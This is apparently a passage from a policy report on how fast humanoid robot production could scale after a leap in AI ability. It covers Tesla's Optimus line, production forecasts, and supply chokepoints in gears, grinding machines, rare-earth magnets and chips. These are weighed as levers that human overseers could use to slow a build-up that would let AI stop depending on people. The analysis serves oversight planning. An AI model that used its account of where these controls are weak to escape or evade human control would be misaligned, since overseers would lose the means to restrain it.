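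By contrast, Smart Analytics Global estimated that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechNode. The two estimates may not conflict. AgiBot rents out many of its smaller X2 robots as performers in China, and one firm could count a rented dancer as "entertainment" while the other counts it as "commercial". Counterpoint's categories are more useful here because they are narrower. They also fit the third-quarter news, in which most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public spaces.

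Factory use is growing from this low base. AgiBot has groups of its larger G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTECH sells mainly to car and electronics makers, and has raised its 2026 target for its industrial model from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

For the question of when AI will stop needing people, the 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses matter more than the 22,000 overall, because robots used for entertainment don't replace workers in places like power stations. If Cotra is right that the main shortfall is in software, a better model could quickly make some of the entertainment robots capable of industrial work. It is hard to say how many, but much of the demand in entertainment and research is for small robots, which can't lift heavy parts such as engine blocks however good their software is.

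### Tesla's line at Fremont

Tesla plans to make far more humanoids than any of the Chinese companies has shipped. In early May 2026 it stopped making Model S and Model X cars at Fremont, California, and gave the space to its humanoid, Optimus. In its second-quarter update, Tesla said that construction had begun after the car lines were removed and that it expected production to start later in the year. On 21 October it announced that production had started.

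Tesla's output of Optimus robots rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in Lambert (2026), *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Most of the robots stayed with Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Those working in its factories did specific programmed tasks in supervised areas, and none of them was the version Tesla means to sell.

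On the October earnings call, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that most of a line for a million robots a year was in place. Reaching that rate, about 20,000 a week, would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing. If August's "several hundred" was about 400 a week, output would have to rise fifty-fold by late 2027, doubling every eleven or twelve weeks. Willow Run's bomber output grew slightly faster than that in the first half of 1943, but Ford was copying an aircraft that already flew, while Tesla hasn't finished designing its robot.

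*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the hand is the main remaining problem. Its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use. An Optimus engineer added that the custom gears were not yet reliable enough. Musk also said that Tesla had to make sure the robot did not wear out after a month of use. The Information's report a month earlier had described fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers who could not maintain quality at volume. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions one remedy Tesla is trying, a glove full of touch sensors that workers can replace when it fails.

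The software isn't ready either. The robots can take days to learn basic tasks, despite hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, but it has no similar fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise, in what it calls the Optimus Academy. At 400 a week, that would take up six months to a year of production. Musk expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and to start delivering robots to other companies then.

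Overseers may not be able to rely on a manufacturer's production forecasts. In 2024 Musk said that Tesla would have one or two thousand robots working in its factories in 2025, and in January 2025 he said that it would build about 10,000 that year. Omdia counted a few hundred or fewer for Tesla in 2025. Counterpoint's count was higher, at nearly 5% of the world total according to Robotics & Automation News (2026), but that is about 800 robots, less than a tenth of the 10,000 Musk forecast.

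Musk came closer to meeting his next target. In October 2025 he promised a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later most of the machinery, the part that money can buy fairly quickly, was in place. In early December 2026 he again gave the fourth quarter of 2027 for large-scale production, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). His record suggests adding a year or two to that date, but the date still deserves some weight because output rose about tenfold between the spring and August.

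### What outsiders can see of it

Tesla is also constructing a building for a second, larger Optimus line next to its car plant in Texas, with a long-term goal of ten million robots a year. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) tracked the construction through drone video, a method open to anyone with a drone and enough time. Work began at the end of March 2026, and by September most of the main steel frame was up and builders were pouring the concrete floors.

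Activity inside a finished plant is much harder to follow. Tesla's October update left the space for Optimus capacity blank and disclosed no output, orders or revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). In December Musk still gave no number of robots (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). The best public figures for weekly output come from a single paywalled news report. The robots also mostly stay inside the company, where they are as hard to count as Germany's test V-2s were.

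Fremont shows another weakness in watching for construction. A company that replaces car lines with robot lines in an existing factory needs no new site and perhaps few new permits, so Lee's local official, who could refuse a permit for a new factory, may have few permits to refuse. In this case, Tesla announced the change publicly because it wanted investors to know.

### How long a robot factory takes to build

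Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly new manufacturing capacity could start up if humanoids suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. They think a new plant in China could take as little as six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual. Their main example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Comparable projects elsewhere usually take two years or more.

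Western companies can save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. The Fremont conversion was within this range or faster, since Tesla announced the start of production less than six months after the last Model S. However, these times cover only the period up to the first products. Full output will take at least another year at Fremont, and at Willow Run it took 18 or 19 months after the first bomber. An overseer who saw a conversion begin would therefore have more than six months before robots came out in large numbers.

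For the size of the effort, the only real guide is RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory that belongs to the American company Agility. It makes perhaps 150 to 500 humanoids a year and has a stated target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach 60% of the target:

6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year

Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. That is about 0.09 robots per square foot, which is at least plausible because car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take 40,000 workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

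The floor space estimate depends heavily on RoboFab's target. Even at the top of the range for its present output, ten million robots would need thirteen times as much space. The staffing estimate looks low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière point out that larger plants should need fewer people per robot, which is surely true, but their highest figure assumes a more than sixfold improvement. Even 800,000 is well below the 2.1 million who worked in the American aircraft industry at the end of 1943, so the need for labour would probably not stop a determined government. But a workforce that large would make the build-up very hard to keep secret, at least until robots staffed the plants.

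Tesla evidently thinks robots need far less factory space than Epoch estimates. At Epoch's density, making a million robots a year would take two plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, but Tesla has fitted its Fremont line into the space left by two car models. The ten million a year it plans for one new building in Texas would need twenty such plants. Either Tesla is much too optimistic or Epoch's density is much too low, and output at Fremont should begin to show which in late 2027.

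### Epoch's ranges for 2030

The forecast assumes that the leap in robot ability, and the resulting rush of demand, comes at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière expect humanoid production to reach about 200,000 a year by then, assuming the doubling time lengthens to about nine months. So far that looks about right. Production in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of 64,000, and doubling every nine months would bring it to roughly 230,000 by the end of 2027. If Tesla kept to Musk's schedule, its one line would by then be producing humanoids at five times the rate Epoch forecasts for the whole world.

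They then estimate the rate for the end of 2030 in two ways. One is to apply the wartime speed-ups. A nine-month doubling time means that output multiplies by about 2.5 a year, which the wartime factor of 1.4 to 2.2 would raise to roughly 3.5 to 5.5. Over three years:

- 200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million a year
- 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million a year

Denain and Rivière round this to between 10 and 30 million.

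The other way is to estimate how many robots factories and suppliers could produce. Companies would spend most of 2028 building plants, which leaves about two years of fast growth. They would also have to wait for more of the precision gears that robot joints need. Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

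The second set of numbers is more trustworthy because it includes the time that nobody can skip. Both sets assume the leap in ability, and forecasts that don't are much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000. IDC's forecast already looks a little low. It implies growth of about 95% a year from about 18,000 robots in 2025, or 35,000 in 2026, and Counterpoint had counted more than that by September.

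### Benjamin Todd's billion

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a much larger figure in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He estimates that if robots could truly replace people in physical jobs, the world could be making a billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under five years. He presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know about manufacturing to correct it.

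He expects falling costs to create the demand. In solar power, each doubling of production has cut costs by about 20%. A humanoid cost about $100,000 when he wrote. A thousandfold rise in production is about ten doublings, so at the same rate the price would fall to $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or a little under $11,000. If the robot worked around the clock for three years, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour, before repairs. Three years is optimistic, since Tesla is still trying to keep its humanoid from wearing out in a month, but even a robot that cost several times as much to run would undercut most wages in rich countries.

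For supply, he imagines that car factories switch to robots, as they switched to aircraft and tanks in the 1940s. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each:

- 90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg of cars a year
- 135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 1.7 billion robots
- at 50% efficiency in the conversion, about 840 million robots

Todd rounds this up to a billion. Readers objected that a humanoid has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, and so needs more work on every part. He accepted that he should have allowed another factor of two, which lowers the estimate to about 420 million. He was right that such corrections hardly matter to an estimate this rough. A factor of two is far too small to explain the gap between his estimate and Epoch's.

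| | Todd | Denain and Rivière |
|---|---|---|
| Time after the leap in ability | Up to five years | Three years, the first mostly spent building |
| Source of capacity | Every car plant in the world | New plants and some conversions |
| Robots in place of each car | About 9 | About 0.9 |
| Supply of parts | Enough, though he mentions possible shortages | Precision gears hold output back |
| Robots a year | About 1 billion | 5 to 10 million plausible |

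The row about cars matters most. Todd converts cars to robots by weight. A car weighs as much as nineteen robots, so even a 50% loss leaves about nine robots per car. Denain and Rivière find that making a robot takes about as much factory floor space as making a car. If every car plant in the world converted at their density, the plants would make around 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure, before accounting for any shortage of parts.

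Both conversion rates rest on little evidence. Todd's ratio uses weight, which is a poor measure of how hard something is to make, and an Optimus has about 10,000 parts. Epoch's density comes from the target output of one small factory. Tesla's plan for Fremont is closer to Todd's ratio, and if the line reaches a million robots a year, his ratio will look more accurate than Epoch's density.

The difference in dates explains much of the rest. If Epoch's plausible range of 5 to 10 million kept growing at the wartime-style rates for two more years, it would reach roughly 60 to 300 million by the end of 2032. The upper end is within a factor of about three of Todd's unrounded figure. Reaching the upper end would require the industry to keep multiplying its output by 5.5 every year when it was already making tens of millions of robots, and no wartime industry did that.

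Todd admits that his timetable fails without the car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, and even in many of its good years, Tesla took about a year to double its car output. If the robot industry started from 50,000 a year and kept doubling every eight months, as it was doing in 2026, it would still take nine or ten years to reach a billion a year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, responded to the estimate with what he called wild guesses. He agreed with Todd about a world in which only people run the build-up. He recalled that combat aircraft production had risen about tenfold in the first year or two of the war, and thought that humanoid production might rise tenfold a year, which would take it from 10,000 to a billion in five years. The wartime figures do not support that rate. After the shock, American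 fighter production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year, which would turn 10,000 robots into 1.7 million in five years. Todd replied that tenfold growth five years in a row sounded like a lot.

Kokotajlo also guessed that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year if superintelligent AI directed every part of the work and governments waived the paperwork. He reasoned that some companies already do the same physical work several times faster than their rivals, as SpaceX does compared with Blue Origin, so the obstacles can't be as rigid as they look. In his view, an AI that had studied the records of every good manufacturer should beat SpaceX by at least as much as SpaceX beats Blue Origin. Todd also expects AI to help, but guesses at a speed-up of two to ten times over anything in the past.

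Musk's company Tesla delivered less than a tenth of the robots he promised for 2025. Much of the trouble has been with hands breaking and gears wearing out. Better engineers, human or not, would probably find better designs sooner, but the only way to learn how long a hand lasts is still to run it until it fails. The need for such tests counts somewhat against Kokotajlo's one-year timeline, though nobody knows how much. If he is even roughly right, a treaty would come too late, and a planning office might too. The conversion of car factories to make robots would at least be hard to miss, because the world would stop making new cars.

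## Robot parts: precision gears and rare-earth magnets

Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful, but shortages of precision gears or rare-earth magnets could each hold up a large increase in humanoid production. Too few factories make the gears. At present growth rates, humanoid makers would run short of them in about 2028 if suppliers did not expand, but suppliers already plan to. Nearly all the magnet factories are in China, and the Chinese government decides which foreigners may buy from them. Losing access to magnets can stop an assembly line within weeks, as carmakers found in 2025, but the export controls do not apply to the Chinese companies that make most of the world's humanoids.

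### What a reducer does

An electric motor small enough to fit inside a robot's knee spins very fast but with little force, while a knee has to turn slowly with a lot of force. A reducer is a precision gear unit that lowers the speed and raises the turning force, or torque. For example, a reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 converts 3,000 revolutions a minute at 1 newton-metre of torque into 30 revolutions a minute at 100 newton-metres, minus losses to friction. The gears must fit very closely, because a little play at the shoulder becomes a large error at the fingertips.

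Robot makers use three main reducer designs. In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a small central gear, which drives several gears around it. These roll along the inside of a fixed toothed ring and turn the output shaft as they go. With 20 teeth on the central gear and 80 on the ring, the ratio is 1 + 80/20 = 5, and two such stages in a row give 25. Because several gears share the load, planetary reducers suit joints that carry weight, such as those in the thighs.

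A cycloidal reducer has a disc with rounded lobes that sits inside a ring of pins. The motor turns an off-centre cam, which makes the disc wobble around the ring. If there are 40 pins and 39 lobes, the disc rotates backward by one lobe for every turn of the motor, so the reduction ratio is 39 to 1. These reducers withstand shocks well and are common in robot elbows.

Of the three types, the strain wave reducer is built around a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth around the outside. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, pressing the cup's teeth into those of a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, which gives a ratio of 200/2 = 100 in a single compact stage. Designers use these reducers where there is little room, as in wrists and fingers.

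### A ceiling of half a million humanoids

Denain and Rivière worked out how many humanoids the world's suppliers could support today. They listed the parts of a fairly simple humanoid without very dexterous hands, then divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in each robot:

- Planetary reducers: 3 million ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids
- Cycloidal reducers: 2 million ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 humanoids
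- Strain wave reducers: 12 million ÷ 12 per robot = 1 million humanoids

The scarcest part limits production to an estimated 500,000 humanoids a year, about thirty times the number made in 2025.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | Trade speed for torque | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | The same, in a small space | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | Measure the force at a joint | 1,250,000 |
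| High-resolution encoders | Measure a joint's exact angle | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a strong straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws or lead screws | The same, for lighter loads | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | Coordinate the motors | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | Drive the joints | 4,545,000 |

Cameras, bearings and batteries are nowhere near a limit. A million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of the cameras made each year.

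All these ceilings assume that robot makers could buy the world's entire supply, but other customers need these parts too. Factories made about 570,000 industrial robot arms in 2025, each with six or seven powered joints. At one reducer per joint, the arms alone would need 3.4 to 4 million reducers, at least a fifth of the total supply of 17 million. Four-legged robots compete for the same parts. Figures from Denain and Rivière imply that each one uses four planetary reducers, so the 81,000 made in 2025 would have taken about 11% of the world's output of planetary reducers.

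Designers have some room to swap one type of reducer for another, but this does not help much. The investment blogger moodywriter13 estimates in *Precision Machine Tools as a Potential Bottleneck for Humanoid Robotics* that strain wave and planetary gears are in over 90% of the joint units that humanoid makers use, with cycloidal gears only starting to appear. Even if all three types were fully interchangeable, 17 million reducers at 22 per robot would be enough for about 770,000 humanoids.

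In the third quarter of 2026 the industry was shipping humanoids at a rate of 64,000 a year. Three more doublings, at eight or nine months each, would bring shipments to the ceiling in the second half of 2028.

Other analysts expect a different part to run out first. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer for policymakers, cites financial analysts who think planetary roller screws and certain sensors are the only parts that cannot yet be mass-produced. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* names strain wave gears among the likely bottlenecks but rates roller screws a more acute risk, because few companies make them and there are few substitutes. It also lists sensors that measure force in several directions at once as a concern, because each needs careful calibration and carmakers do not buy enough of them to have built up an industry.

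Denain and Rivière admit that public data on screws and sensors are scarce and that real output is probably higher than they found. CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that published VerWey's primer, told the US government that estimating demand for robots and their parts is "nearly impossible". Robot makers have no standard list of parts, and private companies see no reason to publish what they buy. An overseer tracking a robot build-up through its parts would therefore need the legal power to demand sales records.

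### Gear makers and the machines behind them

The best-known gear makers are Japanese. VerWey says Harmonic Drive Systems has 80% of the market for the precision gears it makes, and moodywriter13 says Nabtesco makes about 60% of the reducers in industrial robots. In theory, this gives the Japanese government a chokepoint.

Foreign suppliers probably have little leverage over Chinese robot makers. VerWey suspects that market surveys overstate foreign suppliers' position in China, since Chinese robot makers prefer to work with local firms, many of which publish little and sell nothing abroad. Leaderdrive and several other Chinese gear makers are already winning customers from Japanese suppliers. The United States has even less leverage. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* found that Unitree's G1 humanoid contains no American components, while parts labelled as American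 rely heavily on Chinese ones.

Gear makers have had little reason to expand for humanoids. Humanoid makers spent only $16 million on precision gears in 2024, and about five times as much in 2025, according to Machinery Market. That was roughly $8,000 a robot, but still less than half of what makers of mobile robots spent. McKinsey describes a trap in which suppliers will not build dedicated lines until orders are large, and orders stay small because the parts cost too much.

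Gear makers depend in turn on a small group of toolmakers. Gear teeth in hardened steel have to be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, which only grinding can achieve. In April 2025 Bank of America warned that a few European and Japanese companies still dominated the necessary machines and that a shortage could hinder the expansion of humanoid parts production. The investment blog moodywriter13 lists the leading Western makers of gear machines as Reishauer and Klingelnberg in Switzerland, Kapp Niles and Liebherr in Germany, and Gleason in the United States. According to the blog, a machine costs one to three million euros and takes 12 to 24 months to arrive. These figures deserve some caution because the blog gives advice to investors, but long waits are normal for such equipment.

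Orders for grinding machines could give an overseer a year or more of warning, as orders for dies could have at Willow Run. But the same machines also make gears for cars and helicopters. Klingelnberg, the only publicly traded company among the five Western ones, reports its sales by machine type, not by customer. No public source shows whether any of its machines make gears for humanoids.

Refusing to sell gear grinders would restrain a gear maker only slowly, because it could keep using the ones it already had, each of which makes hundreds of thousands of parts in its lifetime. A ban would stop the gear maker from expanding, but only until it found another supplier. Chinese companies such as the state-owned Qinchuan already sell grinders for robot gears at a fraction of Western prices. These grinders are less precise, but a buyer with no alternative might find them good enough.

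The US government has viewed these machines mainly as something the country should stop importing. In September 2025 it opened an investigation into whether imports of machine tools and robots threatened national security, according to The Body Problem's *Sinew*.

### How fast gear output could grow

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became much more capable and demand surged, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million. They point out that gears are much easier to make than chips, because they need no clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres. Chinese suppliers also accept thin margins and work close to their customers, so they can improve a design quickly.

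Wartime growth rates give a rough check on the larger numbers. If the rush began at the end of 2027 and the growth took three years, output would have to multiply by about 2.2 each year for a tenfold increase and by about 3.1 for a thirtyfold increase. Tenfold growth looks realistic, since American fighter production grew faster than that during the war, though gear makers would have to order their grinders early or buy Chinese ones. Thirtyfold growth would have to be faster than the growth in fighter production. McKinsey is less optimistic about strain wave gears. Making them requires special tools and measuring equipment, and robot makers test the gears for a long time before accepting a new supplier.

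*BotQ*, from the American humanoid maker Figure, claims that the company's suppliers can support 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, within four years. If each actuator needed a reducer, Figure alone would use about 18% of the world's present reducer output.

The number of actuators in a robot depends heavily on its hands. Denain and Rivière count roughly 50 in each hand of Tesla's latest Optimus, while McKinsey counts 50 in the two hands together, plus 28 in the body. Even the lower count gives 78 actuators, three and a half times the 22 reducers in the simple robot used to calculate the ceilings. If each actuator needed its own reducer, the world's entire reducer output would be enough for about 220,000 robots like Optimus, less than a quarter of what Tesla wants from its Fremont line. This comparison is crude, because finger gears are much smaller than leg gears and suppliers would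 probably need new production lines to make them. Tesla also designs its own gearboxes, but Tesla or a supplier still has to grind the gears.

Simple grippers would ease the shortage by saving gears. Warehouses and light industry can use robots with grippers, and better software can make up for some of the lost dexterity. The company Physical Intelligence, for example, has performed high-precision tasks with only grippers. But these robots can do fewer jobs, so industry would still need people for work that requires more dexterity. Denain and Rivière think that producing more than 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 would probably require such simple designs.

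A gear shortage would slow every robot maker without any government having to act, which is valuable when governments take a long time to agree. But nobody could choose which makers it slowed or make it last. High gear prices would fund new factories, so the shortage would probably ease within two or three years of becoming serious.

### Why robot motors need Chinese magnets

In most robot motors, electric coils push against permanent magnets. Stronger magnets let a smaller, lighter motor produce the same force. Weight matters especially in a robot's arm, because the shoulder has to lift every motor further down the arm. The strongest magnets on the market consist mainly of neodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnets keep their strength when hot.

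Neodymium, dysprosium and terbium are rare earths, a group of 17 elements that are fairly common in the ground but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit. They are so alike chemically that separating them takes long chains of solvent tanks. Refiners then turn the separated oxides into metal, and magnet makers alloy the metal, grind it to powder, press it, bake it and magnetise it.

China leads at every stage of rare-earth magnet production, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. In 2024 it accounted for 60% of the world's mining of magnet rare earths, 91% of the refining and 94% of the production of sintered magnets, the strongest kind, up from about half of those magnets in 2005. China's position is weakest in mining. Myanmar produced over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, largely in an informal industry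 that sends its ore to China for refining.

The Chinese government can also see the trade in unusual detail. The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* describes production quotas that officials enforce with satellite photographs, video cameras and checks on invoices. By 2024, two state-owned groups held all the mining quotas. Since 2025, companies have had to record every movement of rare earth products in a central state database. China already has most of a working rationing system, which took the American War Production Board a year and a half to set up for metals.

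The weight of magnets in a humanoid robot is uncertain and depends on its size and design. As a rough guide, an electric car's motor needs 2 to 4 kg, and a humanoid's dozens of small motors together probably need a similar amount or less. At 4 kg each, the roughly 50,000 humanoids made in 2026 would contain 200 tonnes of magnets, compared with the 57,000 tonnes China exported in 2025. Ten million humanoids a year would need up to 40,000 tonnes, a serious demand on the industry. At present, though, robots use so little that national magnet figures would not show whether robot production had doubled.

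### From the April licences to the November extension

China had restricted rare earths once before. In 2010 it imposed quotas and licences, and some prices rose as much as tenfold. The World Trade Organization eventually ruled against the restrictions and China removed them.

On 4 April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May while companies waited for licences. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and some cut production or temporarily shut lines. Exports recovered over the following months as China granted more licences, but buyers kept paying extra for magnets made elsewhere.

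Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, was among the products affected. On the earnings call for the first quarter of 2025, Elon Musk acknowledged that the magnet controls were limiting its production, according to the patent-data company Patsnap. How much they limited it is unclear, because Tesla has also had trouble with the robot's hands. The April licensing was still in force when Tesla started its Fremont line in October 2026, so the company had evidently found enough magnets to begin.

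On 9 October 2025 China added five more elements to the list, along with equipment for processing rare earths. The five included holmium, which many magnet makers had been turning to since April as a replacement for the restricted metals. From 1 December, foreign companies would also need a Chinese licence for goods made outside China if these contained more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese processing technology. The IEA estimated that, if China enforced the October rules in full and refused the licences, $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk. That is a worst case, since China did eventually grant licences in 2025.

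The foreign-goods rule never took effect. In November 2025, after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. Two months later it tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. It did not list the products, but rare earths are among those it can restrict under such rules.

On 9 November 2026, the day before the one-year suspension was due to end, China's commerce ministry extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. The ministry gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing has continued throughout, and exporters still need a licence for each sale of the original seven elements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals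 Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* (October 2026) says that China's mineral restrictions had disrupted both Pentagon and commercial supply chains.

### Doing without Chinese magnets

A foreign robot maker that lost its supply could first use up its stocks. Few carmakers had enough in 2025, but storing magnets is not expensive. The IEA estimates a net running cost of about $200 million a year for a stockpile that covers a full year of at-risk imports of rare earth materials and magnets by countries outside China. A single robot maker would need far less. At 4 kg per robot, the magnets for 100,000 humanoids would weigh 400 tonnes and fit in a small warehouse. If governments and companies built such stocks, a cut-off would start to hurt them after a year rather than within weeks.

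Companies could also buy something the rules don't cover. The April controls apply to materials and magnets, so a robot maker could import finished motors, or whole robots, with the magnets already inside. The October rules would have closed this gap by covering parts and assemblies. Neither list includes neodymium, so a magnet without dysprosium or another restricted metal should need no licence. Heat weakens these magnets sooner, so a robot using them might have to work more gently or carry extra cooling.

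Using less rare-earth material takes longer but has worked before. After the 2010 controls, Japan's government and industry developed ways to save rare earths, and the country's total demand is now 30% lower than it was then. One technique saves dysprosium by spreading it along the boundaries between a magnet's crystals, where it is most effective, instead of mixing it throughout the magnet. Patsnap found that only 64 of about 530,000 patents on actuators and motion control dealt with using this technique to save rare earths. No humanoid company was among the ten most active applicants. Robot makers may expect magnet makers to solve the problem.

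Motors can also work without rare earths. An induction motor has no permanent magnets, and other designs use cheap iron-based magnets. These motors are generally larger or heavier for the same torque. A machine bolted to a factory floor could tolerate the extra weight, but it would reduce a humanoid's battery life and speed. The IEA observes that products often contain only a small amount of rare earths but perform much worse without them.

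New suppliers are the slowest remedy. Mining projects take about eight years on average, and companies outside China can wait several years for processing equipment. By 2035, existing capacity outside China and its planned expansions would meet about half of the demand there for mined rare earths, a quarter of the demand for refined ones and well under a fifth of the demand for magnets. New projects would help, but most are mines. With all planned projects included, refineries outside China could handle about two-thirds of the expected mine output in 2035 and magnet plants about one-third, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*.

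The IEA reported a modest fall in the concentration of rare earth refining in 2025, thanks to new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review from the Bank of Finland, also finds that refining is growing outside China but that the quantities are still small. What followed the scare of 2010 is discouraging, because the high prices were temporary and by 2024 China had nearly the whole market for the strongest magnets. To sustain alternatives, governments would have to keep paying for them even when Chinese magnets were cheap and easy to buy.

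### Trade leverage or AI oversight

So far the Chinese government has used rare earths for trade and national security. It suspended the October controls as part of a tariff deal and has renewed the suspension while it negotiates another deal. It treats other metals similarly. On 24 November 2026 it extended a pause in its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States, but continued to refuse goods with military uses to the American armed forces. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, as saying that the controls protect national security and help prevent greater global instability.

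A government that wanted to prevent instability could, in principle, count a reckless robot build-up as a cause of it. China's ban on sales to the American military also shows that it is willing to treat buyers differently based on how they will use the goods. China could likewise ask a robot maker for safety guarantees.

Nothing suggests that China plans to tie its magnet exports to AI safety. On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed to keep the trade truce that expires in January. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on rare earths. The two leaders thus faced AI safety and magnet supply on the same day, but neither report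 mentions a link between them. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China.

If China stopped magnet exports on safety grounds, other governments would find it hard to believe the reason. The cut-off would hurt China's competitors in cars, aircraft and weapons as well as robots, unless officials licensed each use separately. It would also leave Chinese robot makers with more of the market. Foreign governments would probably respond by speeding up funding for mines and magnet plants, so that a second cut-off would have less effect.

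The larger problem is that Chinese companies dominate the robot industry and buy their magnets at home. The Chinese government could ration those magnets too, with help from its database, but it could just as easily order the factories to stop. Other governments come closest to having leverage over these companies through Japanese gears and European grinding machines, but Chinese suppliers are replacing both. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) finds that most key robot components are already made at scale in China, and that moving an established supply chain is costly and disruptive.

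Cutting off the supply of magnets would also leave existing robots working. Their magnets last for years, and owners could repair robots with motors taken from broken ones. An overseer who waited until there were enough robots to be dangerous could stop their number from growing, but would need another way to switch off the existing ones.

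## Chip factories and the tracking of AI chips

Chips are probably the hardest dependence for AI to escape. An AI system can't run without them, whereas a robot with a worn-out motor can take one from another robot. Chips also wear out, very few companies can make the best ones, and a new factory takes three to five years to reach volume production. This makes them an attractive checkpoint for governments, and two detailed proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe how to use it. The main weakness of both is that overseers would first have to find the millions of chips already in use.

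### From quartz to the data centre

Chips are made from silicon, which comes from quartz. Ordinary quartz is plentiful, but the crucibles that hold molten silicon need an exceptionally pure kind, and most of that comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene halted production at both companies in September 2024. The larger one resumed production about two weeks later, so the outage was too short to show how well the industry could manage without them.

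Wafer makers draw a single large crystal out of molten silicon and slice it into wafers, thin discs 30 cm across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, supply about half the world's wafers. A chip factory then builds circuits on each wafer in hundreds of steps over roughly three months. The hardest step is lithography, in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, which the machine produces by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it ships a few dozen a year.

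The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to a United Nations (2025) brief on verifying AI development. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Joining the memory to the processor is also specialised work, and TSMC does most of it in Taiwan. When TSMC's Arizona plant made its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, the wafer still had to be sent to Taiwan for this step.

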